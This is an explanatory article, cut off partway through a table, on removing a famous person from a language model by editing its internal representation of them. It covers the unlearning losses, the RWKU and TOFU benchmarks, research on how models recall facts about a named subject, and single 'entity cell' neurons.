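# Removing a known person from a language model by targeting its internal representation of them

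## What it means to remove a person, and the parts of a model involved

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text piece by piece, using billions of numbers called weights. Training on a vast body of text sets these weights, which come to carry facts about people, including a great many about famous people. Removing a person means changing the trained model so that it no longer supplies those facts but otherwise behaves as before. The study of such changes is called machine unlearning. Much of its early motivation was legal. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets individuals demand, with exceptions, that companies delete their personal data. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) note in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that how Article 17 applies to a trained model is still under discussion.

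In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever certain names came up. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) listed six, including Guido Scorza, then a board member of Italy's data protection authority. Scorza had posted that he had filed a right-to-be-forgotten request under the GDPR, though ZME Science called the link between such requests and the errors far from confirmed. According to 404 Media, typing "David Mayer" or the name of either of two law professors anywhere in a prompt ended the chat with an error message. So did asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left. The errors occurred only in the consumer apps. Software using OpenAI's developer interface got answers as usual, which suggests that a filter in the apps caused the errors and that the model's weights had not been changed.

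A request to be removed from a model can end in at least three ways:

- The model declines to answer. The facts are all still there, and a filter or a trained habit of refusing keeps them from the user.
- The model cannot reach the facts. The weights still hold them, but the computation that used to retrieve them fails, so the answer comes out wrong or vague even without a refusal. A different wording or a little retraining may bring them back.
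- The facts are no longer in the weights.

The third outcome needs a definition because nobody can look a fact up directly in the weights. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) defines it for a single question. The fact has been removed if knowing the unlearned weights doesn't help at all in guessing the answer. In symbols, I(U(θ), Y) = 0, where θ is the weights after training, U is the unlearning procedure, Y is the true answer and I is mutual information. For example, the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it dated from 1949 and the training text reflected that, the unlearned weights should not differ in any predictable way from the actual unlearned weights. In practice, researchers usually run a relearning test instead. They retrain the unlearned model on some of the removed facts, and if other removed facts come back that were not in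 the retraining data, the weights must have held them all along.

The third outcome has a clear meaning for a single fact, such as a founding date, but no agreed meaning for a whole person. The classical definition of unlearning compares the model with one trained from scratch on the same data minus a "forget set". Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the word for this sense. They point out that "forget Stephen King" doesn't specify a forget set, because it could cover his biography, his books, quotations from them or discussion of the film adaptations. By their standard, most work on removing famous people is suppression or editing rather than unlearning. Bogen and colleagues add that even full retraining removes only documents, and a model may still produce something close to what those documents contained.

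### A sentence on its way through the model

A trained model should continue the sentence "Stephen King comes from the state of" with "Maine". The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In this sentence, every word is one token. The model then looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each token, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. The 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3, a common subject of these experiments, has 4,096 numbers in each vector and 32 layers.

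The running vector for each token is its residual stream. A layer adds to this vector and never swaps it for a new one, which Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models*, write as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the token's vector after layer ℓ, a(ℓ) is the contribution of the layer's attention heads, and m(ℓ) is the contribution of its multi-layer perceptron (MLP).

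An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. The vector for "King" starts out the same in "Stephen King" as in "Martin Luther King". It can represent the novelist specifically only after a head has copied information from "Stephen" into it.

An MLP layer processes each token's vector h separately. Apart from a normalization step, it computes m = B·σ(A·h), where A and B are matrices of weights and σ is a simple nonlinear function. Each row of A responds to some pattern in h, and the matching column of B is what the layer adds when that pattern is present. Each row and its matching column form a neuron. Many researchers, including Han and colleagues, therefore describe MLP layers as a lookup store, in which A finds the entry and B holds its content.

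Early MLP layers add facts about the man at "King", the last token of his name (the last subject token). This process is called enrichment, and its result is the person representation. In later layers, attention heads at "of" copy the home state out of this representation, which is called attribute extraction. The model then converts the last layer's vector at "of" into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and "Maine" gets the highest probability if the model has recalled the state correctly.

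Researchers have two main tools for seeing what such a vector contains. One is a linear probe, a small classifier that multiplies each number in the vector by a learned coefficient and adds up the results, for instance to tell novelists from politicians. If a probe can still identify King's profession from the vector after unlearning, the information has survived, whatever the model outputs. A failed probe is weaker evidence that the information is gone, because it may survive in a form that no weighted sum can detect. For that reason, *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), a study of a model trained to stop reporting one attribute of its input, also used nonlinear probes. It also found that training the model's other outputs can weaken the suppressed attribute inside the model, even when the training doesn't directly target that attribute.

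The other tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's vectors as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each direction d is a feature, each number f gives its strength, b is a constant vector, and for any one input nearly all the strengths are zero. Training rewards the SAE for rebuilding x accurately with few active features. Many features have a recognizable meaning, and an experimenter can raise or lower a feature's strength and then run the rest of the model. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) did this with image classifiers. It located the features specific to an unlearned class, changed their strengths, and checked whether the classifier could recognize the class again. For most of the 12 unlearning methods, it largely could. Those methods had produced the second outcome, which tests of the output alone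 could not have distinguished from the third.

### Training on outputs

The standard way to make a model forget is output-level training, which trains the model against its unwanted answers and adjusts whichever weights achieve this. In the table, p is the probability that the model currently gives to a true text or answer about the person, q is the probability of a made-up one, and r is the probability of a refusal. The subscript 0 marks the same probability in the original model. β is a constant that the experimenter sets, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1.

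| Method | Training examples | Loss it minimizes, averaged over examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent (GA) | True text about the person | log p |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | Pairs of a made-up and a true text, with the made-up one preferred | −(1/β) log σ(β log(q/q₀) − β log(p/p₀)) |
| Negative preference optimization (NPO) | True text only | (2/β) log(1 + (p/p₀)^β) |
| Refusal tuning | Questions paired with "I do not know the answer" | −log r |

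Ordinary training minimizes −log p, where p is the probability the model gives an answer, and gradient ascent flips the sign. But log p has no lower limit. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, showed that gradient ascent keeps pushing at nearly full strength on answers the model has already lost, until the output turns to gibberish. Their method, NPO, is direct preference optimization (DPO) without the preferred text. It multiplies the gradient-ascent push by 2(p/p₀)^β / (1 + (p/p₀)^β), where p₀ is the answer's probability before unlearning. This factor starts at 1 and shrinks toward 0 as the answer becomes less likely. With β = 1, an answer that has become a hundred times less likely receives about 2% of the original push. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

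In practice, researchers often add a retain term, which is the ordinary loss on text the model should still be able to predict. Refusal tuning is explicitly designed to produce the first outcome. The other three methods change the likelihood of particular strings. None of these losses specifies where the model stores a fact or covers facts missing from the training text.

### The hypothesis

An attention head can copy only from earlier tokens, so the vector at "King" cannot depend on the words that follow. Whatever the early layers write there has to serve every possible continuation, whether it concerns the person's home state, profession, spouse or books. If many facts about a person pass through this representation, changing it should remove them all at once, including facts that nobody thought to list. It should also disturb the rest of the model less than output-level training does.

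Han and colleagues start from a similar idea. They observed that when a method edits each fact about Jackie Chan separately, the edits conflict and some facts remain in the model, so they optimize the edits jointly toward one shared update.

There are reasons to doubt this approach even before testing it. A question about who wrote *The Shining* doesn't contain the name "Stephen King", so the model has to start from its representation of the book, and editing its representation of King may not change the answer. The edit could also affect what the model knows about other writers, since the vector for one horror novelist may have a good deal in common with the vector for another.

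### Two sets of test questions

Most of the evidence comes from two benchmarks. RWKU, short for Real-World Knowledge Unlearning, covers real people. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *RWKU*, took the 200 with the most Wikipedia page views from a list of famous people. GPT-4 drafted questions about them, and the researchers kept those that Llama 3 8B could answer. That left 13,131 forget questions:

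- 3,268 sentences with a blank to fill in;
- 2,879 direct questions;
- 6,984 adversarial questions of nine types. Some use an alias, some ask in French, German or Spanish, and some run in reverse, so that the person is the answer. The others add an instruction to answer, an encouraging phrase at the end, a role to play, multiple-choice options, background hints or a solved example.

Another 11,379 neighbor questions test closely related facts that the model should keep. With Stephen King as the target, the model should forget who wrote *The Shining* but still know which actor plays Jack Torrance in the film. The scoring measures how much of the reference answer appears in the model's answer. The forget score covers questions about the removed person, where lower is better, and the neighbor score covers the related facts, where higher is better. RWKU provides only the target and the model,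 with no texts to unlearn, so Jin and colleagues used the model to generate training text about each person. RWKU also has no retrained model for comparison. Yoon and colleagues conclude that it measures how robustly a method suppresses knowledge, which seems right. If so, a good RWKU score cannot by itself establish the third outcome.

For *TOFU*, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They taught these to a model by fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples), then tried to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Four sets of questions measure how far the damage spreads, from the forgotten authors to the remaining invented authors, real authors, and general facts about the world.

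Because the authors are invented, a true reference model is easy to make by fine-tuning another copy without the ones to be forgotten. For each question, Maini and colleagues divide the average probability of several wrong answers by that of a reworded right answer, then use a statistical test to compare these ratios between the unlearned model and the reference. With two authors to forget, none of their four baseline methods passed. With larger groups some did, but the models that passed had become unusable. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) reports spurious correlations between the two groups of authors, so training on the remaining ones can teach even the reference model something about authors it has never seen. In a relearning test that retrains on the remaining authors, researchers could mistake this effect for recovered knowledge.

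### Why invented people may be a different case

TOFU imitates a private person who has a single Wikipedia article. Maini and colleagues, who introduced TOFU, ask what it would mean to forget a former president. A president is mentioned far more often, and the model may also store facts about TOFU's people in a different place, because it learns them late, by fine-tuning.

Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, fine-tuned models on biomedical and academic facts the models didn't know. Qwen-2.5-7B learned to recall 99.6% of the biomedical facts when asked directly, but answered only 12.4% of the questions that required chaining two of them. Copying the entity's vector from one layer into another raised this to 50.4% with the best pair of layers. The researchers suggest that new facts are often encoded first in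 early or very late layers, where the model can recall them directly but the middle layers that combine facts cannot use them. If so, the invented authors in TOFU may lack the kind of person representation that a model has for Stephen King, which would make TOFU a poor test of the hypothesis.

Unlearning also proceeds differently for real and invented people. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran NPO on image-and-text models, using identical settings for real faces and for invented identities taught by fine-tuning. Performance on the invented identities collapsed within the first pass through the data, while performance on the real faces declined much more slowly. The researchers suspect that knowledge from pretraining (the original training on a large body of text) is more entangled with the model's other knowledge.

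*Anatomy of Unlearning* (Borisiuk, Savchenko et al., 2026) used NPO to try to remove the same facts, mostly about cities, from Llama 3.1 8B as released and from a copy fine-tuned further on those facts. On well-known facts, the fine-tuned copy's accuracy, as judged by a second model, fell from 86% to 28%. The released model's accuracy fell only from 92% to 79%, and the word overlap between its answers and the correct ones rose. Removing the knowledge added by fine-tuning and leaving the original intact cannot fully explain the larger drop, because the fine-tuned copy ended far below the released model. Fine-tuning seems to have changed how the model retrieves facts it already had.

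*Editing as Unlearning* (2025) compared five editing methods, which rewrite chosen weights, with four basic unlearning methods. Editing tended to do better on facts from pretraining, and the basic methods on facts from fine-tuning. A ranking of methods on TOFU's invented authors, whom models learn about in fine-tuning, may well reverse for real celebrities, whom they learn about in pretraining.

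## How a model builds a representation of a named person and reads facts from it

Researchers usually study recall with short unfinished sentences, such as "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". As with Stephen King's home state, the model combines the parts of the name at its last token, "Jordan", and adds information about him to the vector there. Attention heads also copy information from "plays the sport" into the vector at the final token, "of", so that this vector indicates that the answer should be a sport. The model then copies out the requested fact from the vector at "Jordan".

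Most of this account comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, by Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023). They studied GPT-2 XL (48 layers, 1.5 billion weights) and GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion weights). They took sentences from CounterFact, a widely used set of factual statements, removed the final answers, and kept only the sentences each model completed correctly, which left 1,209 for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J. The sentences are about companies and products as well as people. Both models are old and weak by current standards, but later work on Pythia, Llama and Qwen models supports the outline while complicating nearly every step.

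### Merging the name

*Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023) used 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football to study how Pythia 2.8B, an open research model, combines the tokens of a name and adds facts about the person. For two-token names, attention layers 0 and 1 (numbered from 0) add the first name to the vector at the surname. MLP layers 2 to 6 then transform this vector until a linear probe can read the sport from it. Switching off MLP layer 1 and all the later attention layers at that position caused little loss, and the reduced model gave the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes.

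The five MLP layers have to respond to the combination of first and last names rather than to either one alone, so that Keith Jordan and Michael Smith are not identified as basketball players. Nanda and colleagues tried to explain how individual neurons do this but gave up after six or seven person-months.

The neurons that wrote the sport were already receiving input that depended on the combination of names, so earlier neurons must have done part of the work. This counts against the simplest mechanism, in which certain neurons each detect a pair of names and directly write the sport. A probe for the sport also became steadily more accurate through layers 2 to 4. If the first few layers gave every full name an arbitrary code, unlike that of any other name, for later layers to look up, the probe should have done no better than chance in those first layers.

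The researchers think there may be little more to find, because this task is almost pure memorization. Knowing that Tim Duncan played basketball doesn't help predict that George Brett played baseball, so training has no pattern to exploit and nothing pushes it toward a tidy arrangement. They also expect a large model to store more facts than it has neurons, which would force facts to share neurons. They acknowledge that 1,500 facts are too few to pin down the behavior of five layers with about 10,000 neurons each.

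If they are right, deleting a single neuron could not remove Michael Jordan. Reports of entity cells, single neurons whose suppression harms recall about one entity, suggest otherwise. A shared lookup also makes namesakes a problem. Nanda and colleagues guess that when two well-known people are both called Michael Jordan, the model either ignores the less famous one or looks up a mixture of both and separates them later from context. If it looks up a mixture, removing the basketball player would also damage the model's recall of facts about the other man.

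### Adding facts to the name

Geva and colleagues used vocabulary projection to see what the early layers add. This method takes the model's final calculation, which scores every token in the vocabulary, and applies it to other vectors, such as the one halfway through the model at the end of a person's name. They then listed the highest-scoring tokens.

For the Canadian ice hockey player Mark Messier, the top tokens in GPT-2 XL at layer 25 are mostly unhelpful, such as "Jr", "Sr" and "era". By layer 35 they include "hockey", "NHL", "Rangers", "Canucks" and "Oilers", and by layer 40 they also include "retired" and "jersey". These related words can appear even when the input sentence is about something else.

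To measure this over all subjects, Geva and colleagues defined the attributes rate:

attributes rate = (top 50 tokens that are in A) / 50

Here A is a set of words associated with the subject. It contains the tokens left after retrieving 100 Wikipedia paragraphs for the subject, keeping those that contained its name, and removing common words and short fragments. The set averaged about 1,150 tokens per subject for GPT-2 XL and 1,070 for GPT-J. At the last subject token, the attributes rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%, far above the rate at other positions. Averaging the vectors for the name's tokens before any layer had processed them gave a rate of only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J.

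The attributes rate counts tokens associated with a person, whether or not they reflect true facts about that person. Messier's top tokens also include "Islanders" and "Leafs", two teams he never played for, and both count if they appear in the paragraphs about him. Much of the information the rate captures is probably common to hockey players in general, so erasing all of it could also affect the model's answers about Messier's teammates and rivals.

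Geva and colleagues then tested which parts of the model supply these associations. They set the output of either the MLP layers or the attention layers to zero at the last subject token, for ten consecutive layers at a time, and measured the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL. Zeroing the early MLP layers cut the rate by about 88% on average, while zeroing attention layers cut it by less than 30%. The pattern was similar in GPT-J.

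They also looked at the neurons that contributed most. For Brett Hull, another hockey player, one neuron in layer 4 promoted "hockey", "NHL", "Athletics" and "ESPN". For Leonard Bernstein, one in the same layer promoted "violin", "opera", "composer" and "Orchestra". These examples come from manual inspection, so they don't establish how common such neurons are. But a neuron that promotes "opera" and "composer" presumably helps to represent many musicians, so at least part of enrichment seems to build a person's representation from general-purpose components.

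### When the facts are ready, and by how many routes

Vocabulary projection is a poor guide to when a fact becomes available. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) applied it to the MLP outputs at the last subject token in Llama 3.1 8B. Projected scores were higher for the subject's own attributes than for those of other subjects, as the enrichment account predicts. This advantage was much larger at the final layer than at any other. Before the final layer, it peaked at layer 30 of 32, with a difference of 0.151 in projected score (95% interval 0.039 to 0.267).

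The model can use the facts well before then. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested the same model on 2,000 CounterFact sentences. They froze the vectors at the subject's name after a given layer, so that later layers could read them but not change them, and looked for the earliest layer at which the model still gave the right answer. That layer was 4.61 on average. The facts are evidently present early in a form that later heads can use, though the final vocabulary calculation cannot yet turn them into words. Someone who chose which layers to edit by looking for the most readable output would therefore choose layers that are far too late.

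Hochman and colleagues also test which early layers are needed to retrieve a fact. For the sentence "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they feed Merkel's vector past certain layers to a later one, and give the skipped layers the vectors from a matching sentence about Bill Gates. If the model still outputs "German" and not "English", the skipped layers were unnecessary. Repeating this test gives a minimal path, a set of layers from which none can be dropped.

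| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Average layer by which the fact is ready | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Average length of the minimal path, counting the initial token vectors as one layer | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Minimal paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a different, alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average layer at which the alternative path ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |

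A single layer was rarely enough, which agrees with the five layers Nanda and colleagues needed for the athletes. More important for unlearning, a second set of layers, usually deeper, could also produce the answer for about four facts in five. An edit that breaks only the earlier set might therefore leave the other one working.

This is more worrying if the model ever uses the alternative route on its own. Hochman and colleagues forced it to by intervening in the computation, and they say the alternatives may be leftovers from training that play no part in normal use. The layer where the alternative paths end also depends on the method. When the researchers froze the vectors in skipped layers instead of inserting Bill Gates, Llama's paths ended at layer 17.73 on average. However, the search always took the largest possible jump, so it could easily have missed other paths.

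Early MLP layers may matter more in some model families than in others. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, compared 17 models using 100 sentences that each model completed correctly. They zeroed the MLP or attention updates at the last subject token, five layers at a time, and counted how many of the model's top 50 output tokens were still related to the subject. In most GPT models and in Llama 3.1 8B, zeroing the early MLP updates reduced this count the most. In most Qwen models and in Llama 3.2 3B, zeroing the early attention updates also reduced it sharply.

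Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen models store many of their facts in early attention layers, but their own results are mixed. In another test, they corrupted the subject's name with noise, restored the subject's information, and then cut off one module. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, cutting the MLP layer with the most concentrated effect removed 84% of the benefit of restoration, while cutting the corresponding attention layer removed 8%. They attribute the 8% figure to information bypassing the blocked attention layer.

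The first result has a simpler possible explanation. Blocking early attention keeps the tokens of a name from merging, so the lookup will fail even if the MLP layers store every fact about the person. This would explain the damage in Qwen without any facts being stored in attention, but not why the same treatment damages the GPT models less. Until someone distinguishes between the two explanations, evidence that editing early MLP layers removes a person from Llama should not be assumed to hold for Qwen.

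### How the question reaches the person

The vector at "Jordan" now carries far more than the sentence asks for. To find out when the final token receives this information, Geva and colleagues introduced attention knockout. An attention head at token r gives each token c, up to and including r, a weight between 0 and 1, and copies information from it in proportion:

weight(r, c) = softmax(s(r, c) + M(r, c))

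Here, s measures how well the two tokens' vectors match for that head, and the softmax makes the weights add up to 1. M is normally 0 for every permitted token. Setting M(r, c) to minus infinity makes the weight zero, so none of that layer's heads can copy anything from c to r. The researchers did this for nine neighboring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell.

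Blocking the final token's access to the name reduced the probability by up to 60%, with the largest effect in the middle and upper layers. Blocking its access to the other words reduced it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The final token thus receives the request for a sport before the information about the person. This order held whether the name came at the start of the sentence or later.

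Part of the 60% drop occurs because blocking access to the first token of a sentence harms these models whatever that token is, and in many of the sentences it belongs to the name. When the researchers left the first token accessible, the largest drop was 40%. A further test in GPT-2 XL supports the special role of the last subject token. The prediction usually survived when only that token of the name was accessible, but it typically lost 50% to 100% of its probability when only one of the other name tokens was.

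Attention knockout can miss information about the person that moved to a later word, such as "plays", before the block begins, because the final token can still pick it up there. Hochman and colleagues found this to be common in Llama. In 50.1% of the minimal paths, at least one layer had to pass information directly from the name to later tokens before the fact was ready at the name itself. In Qwen3 8B, the share was 63.8%.

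### Reading out one fact

To detect extraction, Geva and colleagues applied vocabulary projection to the combined output of all the attention heads in a layer at the final token. They counted an extraction event if the top token was the answer the model eventually gave.

| | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Queries with an extraction event in at least one attention layer | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| Queries with one in at least one MLP layer | 31.3% | 41% |
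| Attention extraction events where a head's weights link the name to the answer | 30.2% | 39.3% |

The heads can pick out the answer even when it isn't the most prominent token in the person representation. When the researchers projected that representation onto the vocabulary in GPT-2 XL, the answer ranked 999.5th on average among roughly 50,000 tokens before extraction. After extraction it ranked first, by definition. Extraction also depended on enrichment. When the researchers gave the attention layers the subject's vectors from before the MLP layers had finished enriching them, the share of queries with an extraction event fell by up to half.

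Blocking the name reduced the share of GPT-2 XL queries with an extraction event, in which attention delivers the answer, from 68.2% to 30.2%. Some of the remaining extraction probably comes from copies of the person's information on later words, and some may be answers that the rest of the sentence makes likely.

The last row of the table has received less attention than the rest, but it matters for removal. An attention head doesn't copy a vector unchanged. It multiplies the vector by two matrices, W_V and W_O, which can themselves associate a name with a fact. Geva and colleagues checked this directly from the weights by computing

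G(t, u) = e(t) · W_V · W_O · e(u)

where e(t) is the initial vector for a token t in the name and e(u) is the corresponding vector for a possible answer u. A high value means that a head attending to t raises the score of u. In GPT-2 XL, 30.2% of extraction events involved a head that had the answer among its ten highest values for one of the name's tokens. These heads numbered 150 and were mostly in layers 24 to 45. The few that extracted answers most often each held hundreds of such links.

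Some knowledge about a person may therefore lie outside the early MLP layers. But the examples suggest that much of this knowledge is about names. One head links "van", from the name of the theologian Philippus van Limborch, to "Dutch", "Netherlands" and "Amsterdam". Another links "Sven" to "Swedish", "Norwegian" and "Danish", and "Hiro" to "Japanese". Other links look more specific, such as one from "ito", the end of "Barry Zito", to "Baseball" and "pitcher". The calculation is also approximate, because when the model runs, the head receives the enriched vector instead of the initial one.

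A model that has lost its representation of a person may still predict a nationality from the name alone. If the prediction is correct, the forget score would count it against the method, even though the model has retained nothing about that individual. A fair test would compare the model's answer with its answer for an invented person with a similar name.

### Contributions that add up

Geva and colleagues describe extraction as a query in which the final token's vector specifies a relation and the heads select the matching attribute. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found a less selective process in Pythia 2.8B. They wrote 106 prompts covering ten relations, such as a person's sport, country or university.

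Apart from a normalization step, the model's final score for "basketball" is a weighted sum of the numbers in the last vector at "of". Because the residual stream is itself a sum, the researchers could calculate how much each head added to the score. Each head's contribution can also be divided into the part that came from the name and the part that came from the words after it.

This division gave three groups of attention heads. Subject heads draw at least ten times as much of the right answer's score from the name as from the relation. Relation heads do the reverse, and mixed heads fall in between. Together with the MLP layers at the final token, they contributed the following shares of the right answer's score, leaving out several components that push scores down:

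| Component | Share of the score | Typical effect after "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" |
|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 18% | Raise "basketball" and other facts about Jordan |
| Relation heads | 24% | Raise many sports |
| Mixed heads | 27% | Do both |
| MLP layers at "of" | 30% | Raise many sports |

A mixed head in layer 22 shows how these contributions add up. From "plays the sport of", the head adds 1.082 to "games" and 1.026 to "basketball". From the name, it adds 0.397 to "basketball" and less to "games". The totals are 1.427 for "basketball" and 1.354 for "games", so the head favors the correct answer, even though the larger contribution, from "plays the sport of", would favor "games" on its own.

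Subject heads often copy facts that don't answer the prompt. Another head in layer 22 raises "basketball" even when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". A head in layer 17 responds to the player's name by raising "Jordan" and "Nile", apparently because it processes his surname as the name of the country. Chughtai and colleagues did find a few heads that attend more to the name when the expected answer is a country or city, as the query account predicts, but these contributed relatively little in their examples.

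In *InversionView*, Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) reached a similar view by a different method. They trained a second model to write sentences that would give an attention head nearly the same output as the original sentence did. The head's output encodes whatever those sentences have in common. They applied this method to 25 important heads in the upper half of GPT-2 XL.

For the Austrian political economist Joseph Schumpeter, the sentences for one head all had economists as their subjects. The sentences for another had subjects with a nationality or language from the area around Austria. Different heads thus carried different facts about him. Most heads showed no fixed specialty, and those that copied from the subject tended to carry its best-known attribute regardless of the question. For a prompt about who owned a certain product, one head's output encoded only that the product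 was related to audio.

Huang and colleagues offer another explanation for the extraction events. Geva and colleagues projected the combined output of an attention layer. If some heads in the layer promote everything about Schumpeter and others promote every profession, "economist" can score highest in the combined output even if no head selected it. Huang and colleagues found no reliable evidence of selection in their 25 heads, though they warn that other heads or other models may work differently.

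The additive account seems better supported for these small models, since two unrelated methods led to it and it also explains the extraction events. It also makes forgetting harder to measure. Relation heads and the MLP layers at the final token supplied 54% of the right answer's score, and in Pythia 2.8B their contributions hardly depended on who the person was. In a model with no representation of Jordan, basketball would still get that part of its score, and football and tennis would get similar support. The model would probably name some sport, and would sometimes be right about a basketball player.

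Larger models may spread a person's facts more widely. In Pythia 6.9B, Chughtai and colleagues found a relation head that raised "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham while attending only to the words after the name. They suspected that an earlier head had already copied the sport to those words. When they stopped those words from attending to the name, the head raised the same sports for every player.

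### How far the evidence reaches

All of these experiments use simple facts with short answers and measure only the answer's first token, such as "Wash" for "Washington". The researchers also selected facts that the model already recalled. Chughtai and colleagues narrowed the selection further, mostly to categories such as sports, countries and cities, and note that models recall few facts about any one subject well. For example, models associate Michael Jordan strongly with basketball and only loosely with anything else.

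The attributes rate suggests that the vector representing a person carries many associations, but the experiments that change this vector and observe the answer mostly test one prominent fact per subject. They don't test whether the same vector supplies less prominent facts, such as the plot of a minor novel, a remark from an interview or the name of a cousin. This limits how far the evidence supports removing a person by changing the vector.

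### What each step offers as a target

The step that merges the tokens of a name is a poor target for removing one person. The heads that copy "Michael" to "Jordan" do the same for many other names, so disabling them would damage the model's ability to recognize anyone whose name has more than one token.

The early MLP layers are the natural place to change weights, because a successful edit there would make the lookup for one name return something else before any fact has reached the rest of the sentence. But the edit has to reach several layers, avoid neurons also used for other people, and account for the deeper alternative routes. In Qwen models, it may also have to include attention. A separate question is whether researchers can choose the layers by causal tracing, which restores parts of a corrupted computation to see which ones bring back the answer.

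Changing the person's representation itself while the model runs avoids some of these difficulties, because it doesn't matter which layers built the vector. Hochman and colleagues overwrote the subject's vectors with another subject's from the point where the fact was ready. Llama then lost the right answer in 99.5% of cases and Qwen in 99.4%. When the fact had taken an alternative path, the figures were still 95% and 94%.

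However, for about half of Llama's facts, some necessary information leaves the name before the representation is complete. In the experiment, this helped the overwriting succeed only if the later vectors were also needed. An intervention that only weakens some features of the vector at a middle layer could miss copies of the information that are already on later words. It also leaves the weights unchanged, so at best it prevents the model from retrieving facts that are still stored in them.

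The words that express the relation contain nothing specific to one person that could be removed, since "plays the sport of" works the same way for every athlete. The extraction heads are only slightly more promising targets. Disabling the head that reads out "basketball" would affect every basketball player, and other heads and the MLP layers would still contribute to the answer. Stopping these heads from reading one particular name might work. The model would then fail to recall the person, although the stored facts would remain. Features that mark a name as known or unknown appear to influence the heads in this way.

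All of these targets lie on a route from the person's name to a fact. Chughtai and colleagues point out that this mechanism works in only one direction, so learning to produce "basketball" from "Michael Jordan" does not build a route from a description to the name. By the same reasoning, breaking the route from the name need not affect how the model answers a question whose answer is "Michael Jordan".

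## Single neurons tied to one person

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) found in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* that suppressing a single neuron in Qwen2.5-7B often greatly reduces recall about one entity, even though Nanda and colleagues expect neurons to be shared. They call such neurons entity cells, after the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, a hypothetical brain cell devoted to one person. According to Quanta Magazine's *Concept Cells Help Your Brain Abstract Information and Build Memories* (2025), the idea started as a joke that the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told students in 1969, about a fictional surgeon who erased all of a patient's memory of their mother by deleting the cell for her.

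### Finding a candidate

Yona and colleagues chose 200 popular entities from PopQA, a set of questions about people, places, films and other subjects. For each entity they used short prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". At the last token of the name they recorded the activation of every MLP neuron, which is the number that sets how strongly the neuron adds its output to the residual stream. Some neurons are always more active than others, so they standardized each activation a:

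z = (a − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the neuron's average activation and standard deviation over 399 generic prompts. Every neuron in every layer then received a stability score for the entity:

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

A neuron scores high if it is much more active than usual whenever the name appears, and about equally active whatever the question. A neuron with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 scores 100, but raising the standard deviation to 5 lowers the score to 20. The neuron with the highest score becomes the candidate entity cell.

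The paper lists 100 attributes for these prompts, but its limitations section gives only two prompts per entity. With so few, a neuron can score high by chance if its two activations happen to be close. Standardized activations of 3.000 and 3.001 would give a score of about 18,000, while 20 and 22 would give 441.

But in Qwen2.5-7B, Yona and colleagues found 99% of the top neurons in layers 0 to 5, out of 28, which would not happen by chance. The two exceptions were neurons for "Power" and "Saw", titles that are also everyday words. The score itself probably favors early layers, because attention has not yet copied much from "origin" or "role" into the vector at "Trump", and activations in those layers vary less between prompts. This can't be the whole explanation, since the same score generally picked neurons from a wider and deeper range of layers in other model families.

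### Suppressing the Obama neuron

To test whether the candidate neurons affect recall, Yona and colleagues multiplied a neuron's activation by α while the model ran, lowering α from 1 to −3. At 0 the neuron contributes nothing, and below 0 its contribution is reversed, which they call negative ablation. They scored recall by comparing the log-probability of the right answers with that of the same answers after an unfamiliar name. A score of 1 is normal recall, and a score near 0 means the model does little better than it would with an unfamiliar name.

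The candidate neuron for Barack Obama was neuron 10,941 in layer 2. At α = −3, recall about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall about Donald Trump fell only to 0.996. The model could still continue the prompt fluently.

Yona and colleagues conclude that the neuron is necessary for recall about Obama, but negative ablation can cancel other neurons' contributions as well as removing this one's. Suppose this neuron adds one unit in the same direction as three units from other neurons. Silencing it leaves three of the four units, whereas multiplying its output by −3 leaves none. A large drop at −3 is therefore possible even if the neuron supplies only a quarter of the signal.

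The same test on all 200 candidates gave 131 that passed, meaning that suppression substantially reduced recall about the entity without destabilizing the model.

| Category | Entities | Neurons that passed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48 | 26 | 54% |
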